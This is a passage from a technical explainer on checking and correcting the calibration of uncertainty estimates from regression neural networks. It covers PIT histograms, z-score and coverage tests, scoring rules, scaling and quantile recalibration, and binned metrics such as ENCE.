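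Some models, such as networks with dropout, supply a set of draws from the predictive distribution instead of a formula for it. The PIT value is then estimated as the share of draws below the true value. *Why Empirical p-Values Are Not Uniform* (2026) points out that standard tests assume exact PIT values. The mismatch is worst when the same set of draws is used for every case, because its sampling error then shifts all the PIT values together. If each case has its own independent draws, these errors tend to average out.

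### How many bins

A common rule of thumb, which *Using Distributional Regression Networks to Retrieve Cloud Properties from Solar Satellite Channels* (2026) follows, is to use 10 to 20 bins. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, explains what goes wrong with too few or too many. The analysis measures miscalibration as the area between the density q of the PIT values and the flat density they should have:

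$$\varepsilon=\int_0^1 |q(v)-1|\,dv.$$

Binning replaces q with its average in each bin, so an excess and a shortfall in the same bin cancel. Apart from sampling noise, the binned histogram can therefore understate ε but never overstate it. Kipnis's example is a density that ripples 50 times between 0 and 1, rising and falling by 20%, which gives ε ≈ 0.127. Each bin of a ten-bin histogram contains five complete ripples, so the expected heights are all equal and the histogram does not show the miscalibration.

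With too many bins, each contains so few cases that sampling noise hides the pattern. For N bins and n test cases, the strength of the signal relative to the noise is roughly nε²/√(2N), which falls as N grows. If we want the false-alarm rate and the rate of missed miscalibration to add up to at most R, the largest number of bins is

$$N_{\max}=\left\lfloor\frac{n^2\varepsilon^4}{8\,[\Phi^{-1}(1-R/2)]^2}\right\rfloor,$$

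where Φ⁻¹ is the quantile function of the standard Gaussian. For 5,000 cases and R = 0.1, the formula gives 303 bins of about 16 cases each. These are narrow enough to preserve about 96% of the ripple.

The limit depends on the square of the sample size. With 1,000 cases, the same formula allows only 12 bins, which are far too wide to show the ripple. Few regression networks are likely to have errors like this, though. Overconfidence, underconfidence and bias all produce broad shapes that ten bins show well. The rule of thumb therefore seems reasonable for a first look, although a flat ten-bin histogram is weak evidence against finer miscalibration.

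### The mean squared z-score and heavy tails

The mean squared z-score should be 1 whatever the shape of the error distribution. For the overconfident network, the mean squared z-score is (0.40/0.30)² = 1.78. Its square root, 1.33, is the factor by which typical errors exceed the stated standard deviation. If the errors are Gaussian, the standard error of the mean squared z-score is √(2/n), or 0.045 for 1,000 cases and 0.14 for 100.

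Another common test compares the mean squared error with the mean stated variance. The two tests can disagree, although both follow from the assumption that each error is a draw from a distribution with the stated standard deviation. *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (Pernot, 2024) applied both to nine chemistry and materials datasets whose uncertainties other researchers had already calibrated, and the results conflicted for five of them.

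The cause is heavy tails, meaning that a few values are much larger than the rest. Suppose 999 cases have a standard deviation of 0.4 and one has a standard deviation of 20, and the model predicts all of them correctly. The mean predicted variance is 0.56, of which the unusual case contributes 0.40. If that case has an error of 5, which is unsurprising even though a larger error is quite likely, the mean squared error is only about 0.18. The model then looks badly underconfident, although every predicted standard deviation is right. In the mean squared z-score, the same case contributes (5/20)² = 0.06 before averaging and has almost no influence.

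Pernot confirmed this by removing the cases with the largest uncertainties, up to a tenth of each dataset. In three datasets, the comparison of error with variance moved outside its original 95% confidence interval, while the mean squared z-score stayed inside its own interval in every dataset. In one of those three datasets, which had 13,885 cases, the root-mean-square error was 26% larger than the root of the mean stated variance, with a confidence interval from about 0% to 68%. The mean squared z-score was 0.97, with a much narrower interval of 0.94 to 1.01.

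Pernot computed these confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the test cases with replacement and recalculating the result. In simulations with correctly calibrated uncertainties, the z-score test passed about 95% of datasets, as it should, even when the stated variances had very heavy tails. The other test passed fewer than 80% in the worst case.

The z-score test is less reliable when the errors are heavy-tailed relative to their stated standard deviations, because a few z-scores then dominate the average. In the most extreme simulation, both tests passed only 65% of calibrated datasets. Outliers can also make a bad model pass. In a dataset of 5,905 cases on the elasticity of materials, the mean squared z-score was about 820, largely because of five outlying errors, but the bootstrap interval was so wide that it still contained 1.

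Coverage is less sensitive to extreme errors than the mean squared z-score, because each miss counts once, however large. Adding one case with a z-score of 30 to 1,000 well-calibrated cases nearly doubles the mean squared z-score but changes coverage by only about 0.1 percentage points. In *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty* (2024), Pernot therefore proposes testing 95% coverage instead, using the usual multiplier of 1.96. The multiplier works for many heavy-tailed distributions because the effects of their heavier tails and narrower centre nearly cancel at 95%. For example, ±1.96 standard deviations covers 94.7% of a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to the right variance.

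The coverage test was usable for 23 of 33 materials datasets, compared with 17 for the z-score test, and 18 of the 23 passed. But the cancellation occurs only at the 95% level. In the t distribution above, ±1 standard deviation covers 75% of cases, not 68%, and coverage at about that level was too high in all 33 datasets, so the 95% result is not evidence about the rest of the distribution.

### Random uncertainties that pass

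A model can pass all these checks even when its stated uncertainty contains no information about individual cases. In the Cauchy example from the previous section, with its random scale |z|, this happens because the errors cancel. The 90% interval of a Cauchy distribution is ±6.31 times its scale. When |z| is 1, the interval contains practically every true value. When |z| is 0.1, it is ±0.63 and contains 47%, and when |z| is 0.01, it contains 5%. Over all cases, the average coverage is 90%, and it matches every other nominal level too. The mean squared z-score does not apply to this example, because a Cauchy distribution has no standard deviation. Levi and colleagues note that the same argument holds for Gaussian predictions, although the random scale then follows a less familiar distribution.

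Their experiment shows that this can happen in practice. They trained a network on 50,000 simulated cases, in which the input x was between 0.1 and 1 and the true value was Gaussian with mean x and standard deviation x. They drew every stated standard deviation at random between 1 and 10 instead of using a learned uncertainty. They then recalibrated on 6,000 separate cases with Kuleshov and colleagues' method, which relabels the quantiles. For example, if only 80% of true values fall below the predicted 95% quantile, that quantile becomes the 80% quantile.

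The resulting calibration curve was almost exactly on the diagonal, but the recalibrated standard deviations were still unrelated to the real ones. Relabelling makes the PIT values uniform whatever distribution they had before, so it can't fail this test except through sampling error. The result was the same when the uncertainty output of a network that locates objects in road scenes had random, untrained weights.

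A single scaling factor would make the random uncertainties pass the z-score test too. If the network predicts the mean correctly, the mean squared z-score in the simulation is about 0.037 before scaling, and multiplying every standard deviation by 0.19 brings it to 1. To detect this problem, we have to compare errors among cases with similar stated uncertainties, as binned measures such as ENCE do.

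A model can also pass by ignoring its input, like the one that predicts the same potassium distribution for everybody. Astronomers have tested such a model on galaxy redshifts, which indicate distance and are estimated from a galaxy's brightness in a few colours. *Evaluation of probabilistic photometric redshift estimation approaches* (2020) included a control called trainZ, which gives every galaxy the redshift distribution of the training set. According to *Diagnosing the Effects of Spectroscopic Training Set Imperfection on Photometric Redshift Performance* (2026), trainZ beat the real methods on nearly all the measures in that comparison. It did badly on the accuracy of its single best estimates and on a score for each galaxy's predicted distribution.

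*Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (Harris, Bench and colleagues, 2026) discusses optical pulse sensors, such as those in smartwatches. If a clinician will base a diagnosis on one prediction, the reliability of that prediction matters, not the average over the test set. In the two-group example, the average hid the noisy half's misses.

### What scores and interval widths add

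Proper scoring rules penalise uninformative predictions as well as miscalibrated ones. A score is proper if its expected value is best when the forecaster states the true distribution. The negative log-likelihood, the network's training loss, is one example. For Gaussian predictions, its average over the test set can be written as

$$\tfrac12\Big(\overline{z^2}+\overline{\log\sigma^2}+\log 2\pi\Big),$$

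where the bars mean averages over cases, so the first term is the mean squared z-score.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is another. It integrates the squared difference between the predicted cumulative distribution and a step from 0 to 1 at the true value. For a Gaussian prediction, Harris and colleagues give it as

$$\text{CRPS}=\sigma\left\{2\phi(z)+z\,[2\Phi(z)-1]-\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right\},$$

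where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard Gaussian. The score has the same unit as the target, and lower is better. For the patient with a prediction of 4.6, a standard deviation of 0.39 and a blood test of 5.2, it is 0.40 mmol/l. The model that predicts 3.99 with a standard deviation of 0.50 for everybody scores 0.93 on the same patient.

One patient's CRPS is weak evidence, so we average the score over all patients. When Gaussian predictions are correct, the average is σ/√π, or 0.22 for a standard deviation of 0.39 and 0.28 for 0.50. The score can therefore distinguish two calibrated models that have the same coverage. Even correct predictions have an average CRPS above zero, although Harris and colleagues write that reliable uncertainties give a value close to zero. The best possible score depends on how noisy the problem is, which we usually don't know.

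A model can therefore score better than another and still be worse calibrated. Suppose model A's errors have a standard deviation of 0.50 and it predicts 0.50, while model B's errors have a standard deviation of 0.30 and it predicts 0.25. Model B has the better CRPS (0.17 against 0.28) and the better log-likelihood because its predictions are more accurate. But its 90% intervals cover only 83% of cases, while model A's cover 90%.

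Scores can also barely react to miscalibration. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, simulated perfectly calibrated predictions based on 16 real datasets and then cut every standard deviation by 10%. Counting only changes of more than 3%, they found that the proper scores mostly missed the cut, whereas measures based on coverage usually detected it. The Gaussian formulas explain why. The cut lowers the coverage of a 90% interval to 86% but worsens the average CRPS by only about 0.3%. (Their printed formula for the CRPS has its sign reversed, so anyone who copies it will rank forecasts backwards.)

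In another test, Wibbeke and colleagues multiplied the predictions by 0.9 and found that most scores improved. They treat this as a failure of the scores, but the altered predictions may sometimes have been better. Multiplying a noisy prediction by 0.9 reduces its expected squared error whenever the noise is more than about 23% of the true value.

The average width of the intervals measures sharpness. Model A's 90% intervals are 1.64 wide and model B's are 0.82, but B's are narrower partly because its standard deviation is too small, which makes them miss too often. With the correct standard deviation of 0.30, B's intervals would be 0.99 wide, and this is the width to compare with A's. Width alone is not evidence of calibration, since a model can produce narrow intervals regardless of how often they contain the true value.

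The interval score is the interval's width plus a penalty for misses. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside. Our patient's interval, 3.96 to 5.24, scores 1.28 if the blood test is 5.2 and 4.48 if it is 5.4. This score is proper too, so a sharper but overconfident model can still get a better score.

Wibbeke and colleagues instead favour ENCE and the coverage width-based criterion, which multiplies the average width by a penalty if coverage is below the nominal level. Their settings multiply the width by 8.4 when a 90% interval covers 86% of cases. But the factor also jumps from 1 to 2 as soon as coverage falls below 90%, which happens by chance about half the time for a calibrated model.

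Whether a recalibration method appears to work can depend on the measure used. When Wibbeke and colleagues applied four methods to networks trained on the 16 datasets, at least one measure improved and another got worse in nearly every case. Researchers comparing methods should therefore choose their measures before they see the results.

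## One correction for every prediction

If the stated uncertainties fail the checks over all cases, the simplest repair is to fit one correction on the calibration set and apply it to every prediction. The two common corrections are a scaling factor, which multiplies every stated standard deviation by the same number, and quantile recalibration, which changes the probability assigned to each predicted quantile. Neither requires retraining the network.

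### A single scaling factor

The rescaling formula for the training loss also holds on the calibration set. If zᵢ is the z-score of calibration case i and we replace every stated standard deviation σ with sσ, the average Gaussian loss over the n cases is

$$L(s)=\log s+\frac{1}{2s^2}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i^2+\text{terms without } s.$$

On the training data the mean squared z-score has to be about 1, but the network hasn't seen the calibration cases, so here it can take any value. To find the best s, we set the derivative to zero:

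$$\frac1s-\frac{1}{s^3}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i^2=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad s^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i^2.$$

The best factor, s, is the square root of the mean squared z-score. If the mean squared z-score is 2.25, s is 1.5, and the average loss falls from 1.13 to 0.91, omitting terms that don't depend on s. Our patient's prediction stays at 4.6 mmol/l, but the standard deviation rises from 0.39 to 0.585 mmol/l and the 90% interval widens from 3.96–5.24 to 3.64–5.56 mmol/l.

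Levi and colleagues proposed this method for regression, but their printed formula has a sign error, so minimising it drives the factor to zero. The formula also wrongly halves the logarithm, so correcting only the sign gives a factor that is √2 times too large. *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging* (Laves, Ihler and colleagues, 2021) gives the correct formula.

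Estimating a single scaling factor takes little data. If the errors are Gaussian, the factor's relative standard error is 1/√(2n), or 5% for 200 calibration cases and 2.2% for 1,000. Outliers are a bigger problem, since one z-score of 30 among 200 otherwise well-calibrated cases raises the factor from 1 to 2.3 and so more than doubles the width of every interval.

The factor also treats bias as spread. The predictions of the biased network from the previous section are 0.20 mmol/l too low on average. If its predicted standard deviation is 0.40 mmol/l, which matches the true spread of its errors, the factor is 1.12 and raises the standard deviation to 0.447 mmol/l. The 90% intervals then have the right coverage, but most of the patients they miss have potassium above the interval. Adding 0.20 mmol/l to every prediction would be a better correction.

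Laves and colleagues tested scaling on four medical imaging tasks, including estimating children's ages from images of their hands, with three network designs for each task. They calculated total uncertainty by combining the network's variance output with the spread over repeated dropout runs. All 12 fitted factors were above 1, ranging from 1.26 to 3.98. One of the age networks had a factor of 2.54, and before correction its 90% intervals contained only about 50% of the true values. A factor of 2.54 implies similar coverage, since 1.645 / 2.54 = 0.65, and an interval extending 0.65 standard deviations either side of the mean covers 48% of a Gaussian.

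Other networks need almost no correction. *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* (2026) reports factors consistently close to 1 for models of atomic energies trained on the likelihood. The networks in the medical study were also trained on the likelihood, so we can't tell from the training loss alone whether a network needs correction.

The natural form of correction depends on what the model outputs. *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET* (2026), a comparison on 22 datasets of drug properties, uses a multiplier only for methods that predict a total standard deviation. For models that give only a point prediction, it assigns every case the same standard deviation, the root-mean-square error on the calibration set. Dropout and ensembles give a spread that leaves out measurement noise, so the comparison adds a constant variance, also fitted by likelihood. Adding a constant keeps the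 ranking of the cases but brings their uncertainties closer together. If two cases have spreads of 0.1 and 0.3 and the added variance is 0.16, their standard deviations become 0.41 and 0.50.

### A factor below 1 in cosmology

The correction can also make intervals narrower, as it did in *Model-independent calibration of gamma-ray bursts with Bayesian neural networks* (Caterino, Demianski and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted to measure cosmic distances with gamma-ray bursts, which telescopes can detect much farther away than most of the supernovae used for this purpose. They first had to tie the bursts' brightness to known distances, so they used 1,701 supernova light curves to build a network that predicts distance from redshift, with 70% of the data for training, 15% for calibration and 15% for testing.

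A single factor, fitted on the calibration subset with the open-source library described in *Uncertainty Toolbox* (2021), reduced the miscalibration area on the test subset from 0.09 to 0.02, averaged over five training runs. The mean stated variance fell from 0.264 to 0.126, which implies that the factor multiplied the standard deviations by about 0.69, so the original intervals were too wide. Recalibration improves both calibration and sharpness when a network is underconfident, but it widens the intervals of an overconfident one.

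The test subset had at most 255 light curves. With that many independent cases, even a perfectly calibrated network would have an area of about 0.02 by chance, so the result shows no sign of remaining miscalibration on average. But supernovae are scarce at high redshift, and Caterino and colleagues use the network up to a redshift of 1.5. A factor that suits the more common redshifts could be wrong at high redshift with little effect on the area.

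The factor also can't correct isolated errors in the stated uncertainty. Repeated dropout runs sometimes produced spikes in the variance at single redshifts, and the spikes appeared in different places each time. Before using the uncertainties for gamma-ray bursts, the researchers replaced any value above 1.5 times its local median with that median.

### Recalibrating the quantiles

Kuleshov and colleagues correct the whole distribution instead of its width. We first compute the PIT value of every calibration case. For each level p, we then find the share of these values that are at or below p, which gives an increasing map R(p). If the model is calibrated, R(p) = p apart from sampling error. Finally, we replace every predicted cumulative distribution F(y) with R(F(y)). If R is continuous and strictly increasing, and we know it exactly, the new PIT values are uniform:

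$$P\big(R(F_X(Y))\le p\big)=P\big(F_X(Y)\le R^{-1}(p)\big)=R\big(R^{-1}(p)\big)=p.$$

Suppose only 80 of 100 calibration values fall below their predicted 95% quantile, so R(0.95) = 0.80. Our patient's predicted 95% quantile is 4.6 + 1.645 × 0.39 = 5.24 mmol/l. After recalibration, 5.24 is the 80% quantile, and the predicted chance of a higher result rises from 5% to 20%.

The new 95% quantile is the old quantile at the level that 95 of the 100 PIT values fall below. Suppose this level is 99.9%. The stated 99.9% quantile is 3.09 standard deviations above the prediction, so the new 95% quantile is 4.6 + 3.09 × 0.39 = 5.81. These numbers are rough because, with 80 of 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 71% to 87%.

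Kuleshov and colleagues recommend fitting R by isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing function with the smallest squared distance from a set of points, here the PIT values paired with their observed shares. Since the shares already rise with the PIT values, the fitted function passes through every point. Utpala and Rai (2020) point out in *Quantile Regularization* that isotonic regression therefore does no smoothing and can overfit. The fitted function also has a corner at each point, so the recalibrated density jumps there.

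The jumps matter if we score the model by its likelihood. The recalibrated density is the original density multiplied by the slope of R. With straight lines between the points, this slope depends on the random gaps between neighbouring PIT values. *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression* (2023) found that such a map made the negative log-likelihood significantly worse. Dheur and Ben Taieb, who wrote the paper, replaced each step in the observed shares with a smooth S-shaped curve, which improved calibration without a large increase in the negative log-likelihood.

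The calibration set also limits how far into the tails the map can go. If we use the observed shares directly, R reaches 1 at the largest calibration PIT value, so every recalibrated distribution gives zero probability to anything beyond that level. Dividing the counts by n + 1 instead of n avoids this false certainty. With 100 calibration cases, the method then gives no finite quantile above about the 99% level. Dheur and Ben Taieb show that this version is a special case of conformal prediction and has the same kind of coverage guarantee.

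### Choosing between the two

The scaling factor can't change the shape of the distribution. If the model in the two-group example predicts a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2.24 for every case, the mean squared z-score is 1, so the factor is 1 and changes nothing. The nominal 99% intervals cover only 97.3% of cases, while the 50% intervals cover 63%. Quantile recalibration corrects both, widening the 99% interval from ±5.76 to ±6.98 and narrowing the 50% interval from ±1.51 to ±1.08.

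Laves and colleagues saw a similar pattern in some of their results. After scaling, the 99% intervals had about the right coverage for every network, but intervals at lower levels were sometimes too wide. They suspect that the Gaussian assumption was too strong in these cases and that the calibration sets may have been too small.

Quantile recalibration can also move the point prediction, which scaling never does. The new median is the old quantile at level R⁻¹(0.5). For the network whose predictions are 0.20 mmol/l too low, this is the old 69% quantile, which is half a standard deviation above the old median. Every median therefore moves up by exactly 0.20 mmol/l, which corrects the error. If the stated standard deviations varied, each median would move by half its own standard deviation, which would be too much for some patients and too little for others. Kuleshov and colleagues say that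 the corrected median gets worse only if the calibration data are insufficient or the data distribution changes. Users who want to keep the original prediction can report it alongside the recalibrated interval.

The quantile map needs more data than the factor to reach the same precision, especially in the tails. With Gaussian errors and 200 calibration cases, sampling error shifts the coverage of a 90% interval by about 1.7 percentage points for the factor and 2.1 for the map. For a 99% interval, the shifts are 0.4 and 0.7 points. The map would need about one and a half times as many cases to match the factor at 90%, and more than three times as many at 99%. The factor's advantage comes from the Gaussian assumption, so it disappears if that assumption is wrong. The map is also much less sensitive to outliers, because a z-score of 30 counts as one more case with a PIT value near 1.

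More flexible corrections are more likely to overfit. Laves and colleagues also tried recalibrating with a small neural network. They measured calibration error as the average gap, in percent, between stated variance and squared error. On their smallest dataset, with 600 calibration images, the network raised one model's error from 0.11 to 0.36, while the single factor raised it only to 0.15. On the three larger datasets, the two methods did about equally well.

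For many networks, the choice between a scaling factor and a quantile map may make little difference. Jordahn and colleagues tried isotonic regression instead of rescaling on the standard two-output networks in their comparison and found no significant improvement. Levi and colleagues found the two methods about equally good for object detection. It is reasonable to start with the scaling factor and use the quantile map if the PIT histogram is still clearly not flat after scaling.

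### The evidence for quantile recalibration

The first experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Kuleshov and colleagues used eight small datasets of 194 to 8,192 cases. Recalibration reduced the calibration error of a dropout network on all eight, in one case from 0.205 to 0.017. For Bayesian linear regression, the error fell on six datasets and rose slightly on the other two. On a larger task, estimating depth from photographs, recalibration reduced the error from 0.055 to 0.024.

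They also forecast daily sales of a grocery item and used the forecasts to decide how much a simulated shop should order. The shop earned $61,690 with the recalibrated network, compared with $60,894 with a deep ensemble and $60,082 with a network that used a different form of dropout. The comparison did not include the same network without recalibration, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from recalibration.

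Although Kuleshov and colleagues advise using a separate calibration set, they fitted the map on the training set in these experiments and saw no significant overfitting. One reason may be that their networks' uncertainty came from the spread of predictions across dropout runs. Training had not matched this spread to the training errors, so comparing the two could still show miscalibration. A network with a variance output would already look calibrated on its training data, and the map would have little to correct.

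Dheur and Ben Taieb ran a much larger comparison in 2023, on 57 tabular datasets with up to 50,000 cases each. They used 65% of each dataset for training, 10% for validation, 15% for calibration and 10% for testing. Their networks predicted either a mixture of three Gaussians or 64 quantiles, and many were miscalibrated. Correcting them after training gave significantly better average calibration than adding a calibration penalty to the training loss. But the penalties often gave a better CRPS, partly because Dheur and Ben Taieb had chosen the penalty strength so that the CRPS on validation data rose by at most 10%. Combining a penalty with a later correction did not significantly improve calibration, and worsened both the CRPS and the likelihood.

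### Calibrating during training

The penalty methods are meant to avoid needing a separate calibration set. Utpala and Rai add a term to the loss that grows as the PIT values of the training cases depart from a uniform distribution. On a concrete-strength dataset, the penalty reduced a dropout network's calibration error from 59% to 35%, while its root-mean-square error rose from 8.61 to 8.98. On a yacht dataset, calibration also improved, but the root-mean-square error rose from 3.55 to 5.50.

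In *Heteroscedastic Calibration of Uncertainty Estimators in Deep Learning*, Venkatesh and Thiagarajan (2019) instead replace σ in the Gaussian loss with the spread of predictions across dropout runs, so that training adjusts the spread to the errors. Calibration error was lower than with ordinary dropout on seven of eight datasets. They prefer this to recalibration because, as Levi and colleagues showed, recalibration can make even random uncertainties look calibrated. But the method still fits the spread to training errors, which are usually smaller than errors on new cases.

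In *Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression*, Dheur and Ben Taieb (2024) combined the two approaches. At each training step, their method computes a smooth quantile map from the current batch and minimises the loss of the recalibrated distribution, so the network learns to work with the correction. On the same 57 datasets, this gave a better likelihood than ordinary quantile recalibration, with similar calibration and no significant difference in CRPS. Each training step took nearly twice as long, and the method still needed a final recalibration on held-out data because the earlier maps were computed from training data.

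### What a global correction leaves unchanged

Multiplying every standard deviation by the same number can't change which cases are more uncertain, or by how much. If the network gives one patient twice the standard deviation of another, the ratio is still two after scaling. The same is true of quantile recalibration when the outputs are Gaussian. Each new quantile is

$$q_p(x)=\mu(x)+c_p\,\sigma(x),\qquad c_p=\Phi^{-1}\big(R^{-1}(p)\big),$$

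and c_p is the same for every case. The map replaces the usual multipliers, such as 1.645, with better ones for the average case, but the relative widths of the intervals stay as they were.

In the original two-group example, where the model predicts the same mixture of two Gaussians for every case, the mean squared z-score is 1 and the PIT values are uniform. Neither correction therefore has any effect, and the 90% intervals still cover only 80% of the noisy half.

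A global correction can harm a group that was already calibrated. Suppose another model distinguishes the two halves but underestimates the difference between them. It predicts Gaussians with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, when the true values are 1 and 3. The mean squared z-score is (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5, so the correction multiplies every standard deviation by √2.5 ≈ 1.58, including those that were already correct.

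| | True spread | Stated spread before | Coverage of 90% intervals before | Stated spread after | Coverage of 90% intervals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet half | 1 | 1 | 90% | 1.58 | 99% |
| Noisy half | 3 | 1.5 | 59% | 2.37 | 81% |
| All cases | | | 74% | | 90% |

The overall coverage is now right, but the intervals are 58% too wide for the quiet half and still too narrow for the noisy half. Quantile recalibration gives almost the same result, with a multiplier of about 2.62 instead of 2.60.

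*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) shows the same limit in real forecasts. It covers 14 large pretrained forecasting models, which predict several steps ahead on data they were not trained on. Quantile recalibration raised the coverage of one model's 90% intervals for daily traffic in Seattle from 77% to 91%. Across 42 datasets, it reduced the average calibration error by 37% when all forecast steps were measured together, but by only 19% when each step was measured separately. By the separate measure, about 38% of the model-dataset combinations did not improve.

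These corrections were fitted on the earliest 20% of each series and tested on later data. When the calibration data were instead drawn at random from the whole period, the reduction for all steps together rose from 37% to 67%. Part of the shortfall therefore comes from changes over time, which no correction fitted on past data can account for.

The study also proves a limit on how much a single map can reduce the error at each step. Suppose 95% of true values fall below the stated 90% quantile one hour ahead, but only 85% do so one day ahead. The average is correct, but each step is off by 5 percentage points. Lowering the quantile reduces the error one hour ahead but increases it one day ahead, and raising it does the reverse. In general, a single map cannot bring the error averaged over the steps below half the amount hidden by pooling them. Here pooling hides 5 points, so the limit is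 2.5 points.

Errors that depend on the predicted value persist in the same way. When one model predicted congestion in Seattle, 29% of the true speeds were above its 90% quantile, instead of 10%. When it predicted high speeds, fewer than 10% were, so the two errors largely cancelled in the overall coverage. Recalibration shifted the quantiles for slow and fast traffic in the same direction, so it only reduced the part of the calibration error that depends on the predicted value from 0.040 to 0.038.

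## Checking calibration region by region

The calibration errors that remain after a global correction cancel when we average over all cases, so we have to look for them in smaller groups. We choose a variable, sort the test cases by it and divide them into bins. In each bin we compare the predicted uncertainty with the observed errors, and then we plot the bins side by side. A summary number makes models easier to compare but doesn't show where the miscalibration is, so it is best to look at the plot first.

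### Choosing the variable and the bins

The variable we sort by determines which requirement we test. Sorting by the stated standard deviation tests consistency. Sorting by the predicted value tests whether the spread is right for low, middle and high predictions. Sorting by an input feature, such as the patient's age, tests adaptivity for that feature, and categories such as sex or hospital can serve directly as bins. A model can pass for one variable and fail for another, so we should repeat the check for each variable that matters to the user. The true value is a poor choice because even a perfectly calibrated model can fail that check.

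Levi and colleagues sort the cases by stated standard deviation and cut the list into bins with equal numbers of cases. For each bin B_j, which holds n_j cases, they calculate the root of the mean stated variance (RMV) and the root-mean-square error (RMSE):

$$\text{RMV}_j^2=\frac{\sum_{i\in B_j}\sigma_i^2}{n_j},\qquad \text{RMSE}_j^2=\frac{\sum_{i\in B_j}(y_i-\mu_i)^2}{n_j}.$$

Their reliability diagram plots one point per bin, with the RMV on the horizontal axis and the RMSE on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal mean that the stated and observed errors agree, and points above it mean overconfidence. If the points fall on both sides of the diagonal, no single scaling factor can correct them all.

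Some researchers use bins of equal width instead. This works badly when a few stated uncertainties are very large. If one standard deviation is 20 and the rest lie between 0.2 and 0.8, the first of ten equal-width bins contains every case but one.

As with the PIT histogram, a few large bins can hide errors that cancel within them, while many small bins give noisy estimates. For Gaussian errors, the RMSE of k cases has a relative standard error of about 1/√(2k), which is 7% for 100 cases and 16% for 20. Wibbeke and colleagues suggest about 100 cases per bin and at least 500 to 1,000 in total, though they call the per-bin figure an educated guess. According to *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* (Pernot, 2023), many studies use 10 to 15 bins and some use far more. One rule of thumb is to use the square root of the number of cases, or about 70 bins for 5,000 cases.

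### Four ways to summarise the bins

The most common summary is the expected normalized calibration error, or ENCE, which Levi and colleagues introduced. It is the average relative gap between stated and observed error over N bins:

$$\text{ENCE}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{|\text{RMV}_j-\text{RMSE}_j|}{\text{RMV}_j}.$$

If a bin has a stated standard deviation of 0.40 mmol/l and an RMSE of 0.50, it contributes 25%.

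The uncertainty calibration error, or UCE, which Laves and colleagues use, compares variances and weights each bin by its share of the M test cases:

$$\text{UCE}=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{n_j}{M}\,\big|\text{MSE}_j-\text{MV}_j\big|.$$

Here MSE is the mean squared error and MV is the mean stated variance. Laves and colleagues use bins of equal width. They also average the squared error over the separate dropout runs instead of using the error of the averaged prediction, and acknowledge that this can bias the result. The UCE is in squared units, so switching potassium from mmol/l to mg/dl would multiply the UCE by about 15 but leave the ENCE unchanged. Wibbeke and colleagues add that bins with large uncertainties can dominate the UCE, which makes it more sensitive to outliers.

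We can also calculate the mean squared z-score in each bin, which should be 1. *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values* (Pernot, 2024) summarises these values as

$$\text{ZMSE}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big|\ln \overline{z^2}_j\big|,$$

where the bar means the average over bin j. The logarithm treats a mean squared z-score of 2 as just as bad as one of 0.5. An earlier version used the variance of the z-scores, which ignores any bias within a bin. If every prediction in a bin is too low by one stated standard deviation, the mean squared z-score rises by 1 but the variance stays the same.

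Finally, we can measure coverage in each bin, which is the fraction of true values that fall inside their intervals. To compute the quantile calibration error of Küppers and colleagues, we bin predictions by their stated standard deviation and average the gap between coverage and the nominal level, weighting each bin by its size. Unlike the other three measures, binned coverage depends on the shape of the error distribution as well as the size of the errors. It is the most direct check for someone who will use the intervals, but it tests only one nominal level at a time.

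When the bins are based on stated uncertainty, all four measures test calibration given that uncertainty. The same formulas work for bins based on other variables, but comparing RMSE with RMV is less reliable there. Each bin can contain very different stated uncertainties, and a few large ones can dominate its mean variance, as they can over the whole test set. Binned z-scores and coverage are safer for bins based on age or predicted value.

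The measures can disagree about whether a correction helped. In an example from the previous section, a model predicted standard deviations of 1 and 1.5 when the true values were 1 and 3, and multiplying both predictions by 1.58 corrected the overall coverage. The results below use one bin for each half and ignore sampling error.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ENCE | 50% | 32% |
| UCE | 3.4 | 2.4 |
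| Mean squared z-score in the quiet and noisy halves | 1 and 4 | 0.4 and 1.6 |
| ZMSE | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Average coverage gap of 90% intervals | 16 points | 9 points |

The ZMSE doesn't change, because the factor moves the quiet half away from 1 by as much as it moves the noisy half towards 1. The ENCE falls because it divides by the stated uncertainty. Stating half the true spread gives a gap of 100%, while stating twice the true spread gives only 50%, and the gap from overstating can't exceed 100%. Widening the uncertainties can therefore lower the ENCE even if they match the errors no better from bin to bin.

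Wibbeke and colleagues nevertheless recommend the ENCE. In another test on their simulated predictions, they distorted the means by up to 10% in one direction and the standard deviations by up to 10% in the other. The ENCE and the UCE usually got worse, as they should, while binned coverage and the measures based on calibration curves improved for about half of the datasets. Detection was least reliable on the smallest datasets, one of which had only 206 cases. They also list as an advantage that the ENCE has no settings for the user to choose, but the user must choose the number of bins. Their results did not change substantially when they used 7 or 15 bins instead of 10. But they compared values before and after the distortion with the same number of bins, so the test could not show that the value itself depends on that number.

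### A calibrated model has an ENCE above zero

Suppose a model states the correct standard deviation σ for every case and its errors are Gaussian. We divide M test cases into N equal bins, so each bin holds M/N cases. By chance, the RMSE in a bin will be a little above or below σ, with a relative standard deviation of about √(N/(2M)). The ENCE averages the sizes of these gaps without their signs, so gaps in opposite directions can't cancel. A Gaussian variable centred on zero has an average absolute value of √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Therefore

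$$\text{ENCE}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{N}{2M}}=\sqrt{\frac{N}{\pi M}}.$$

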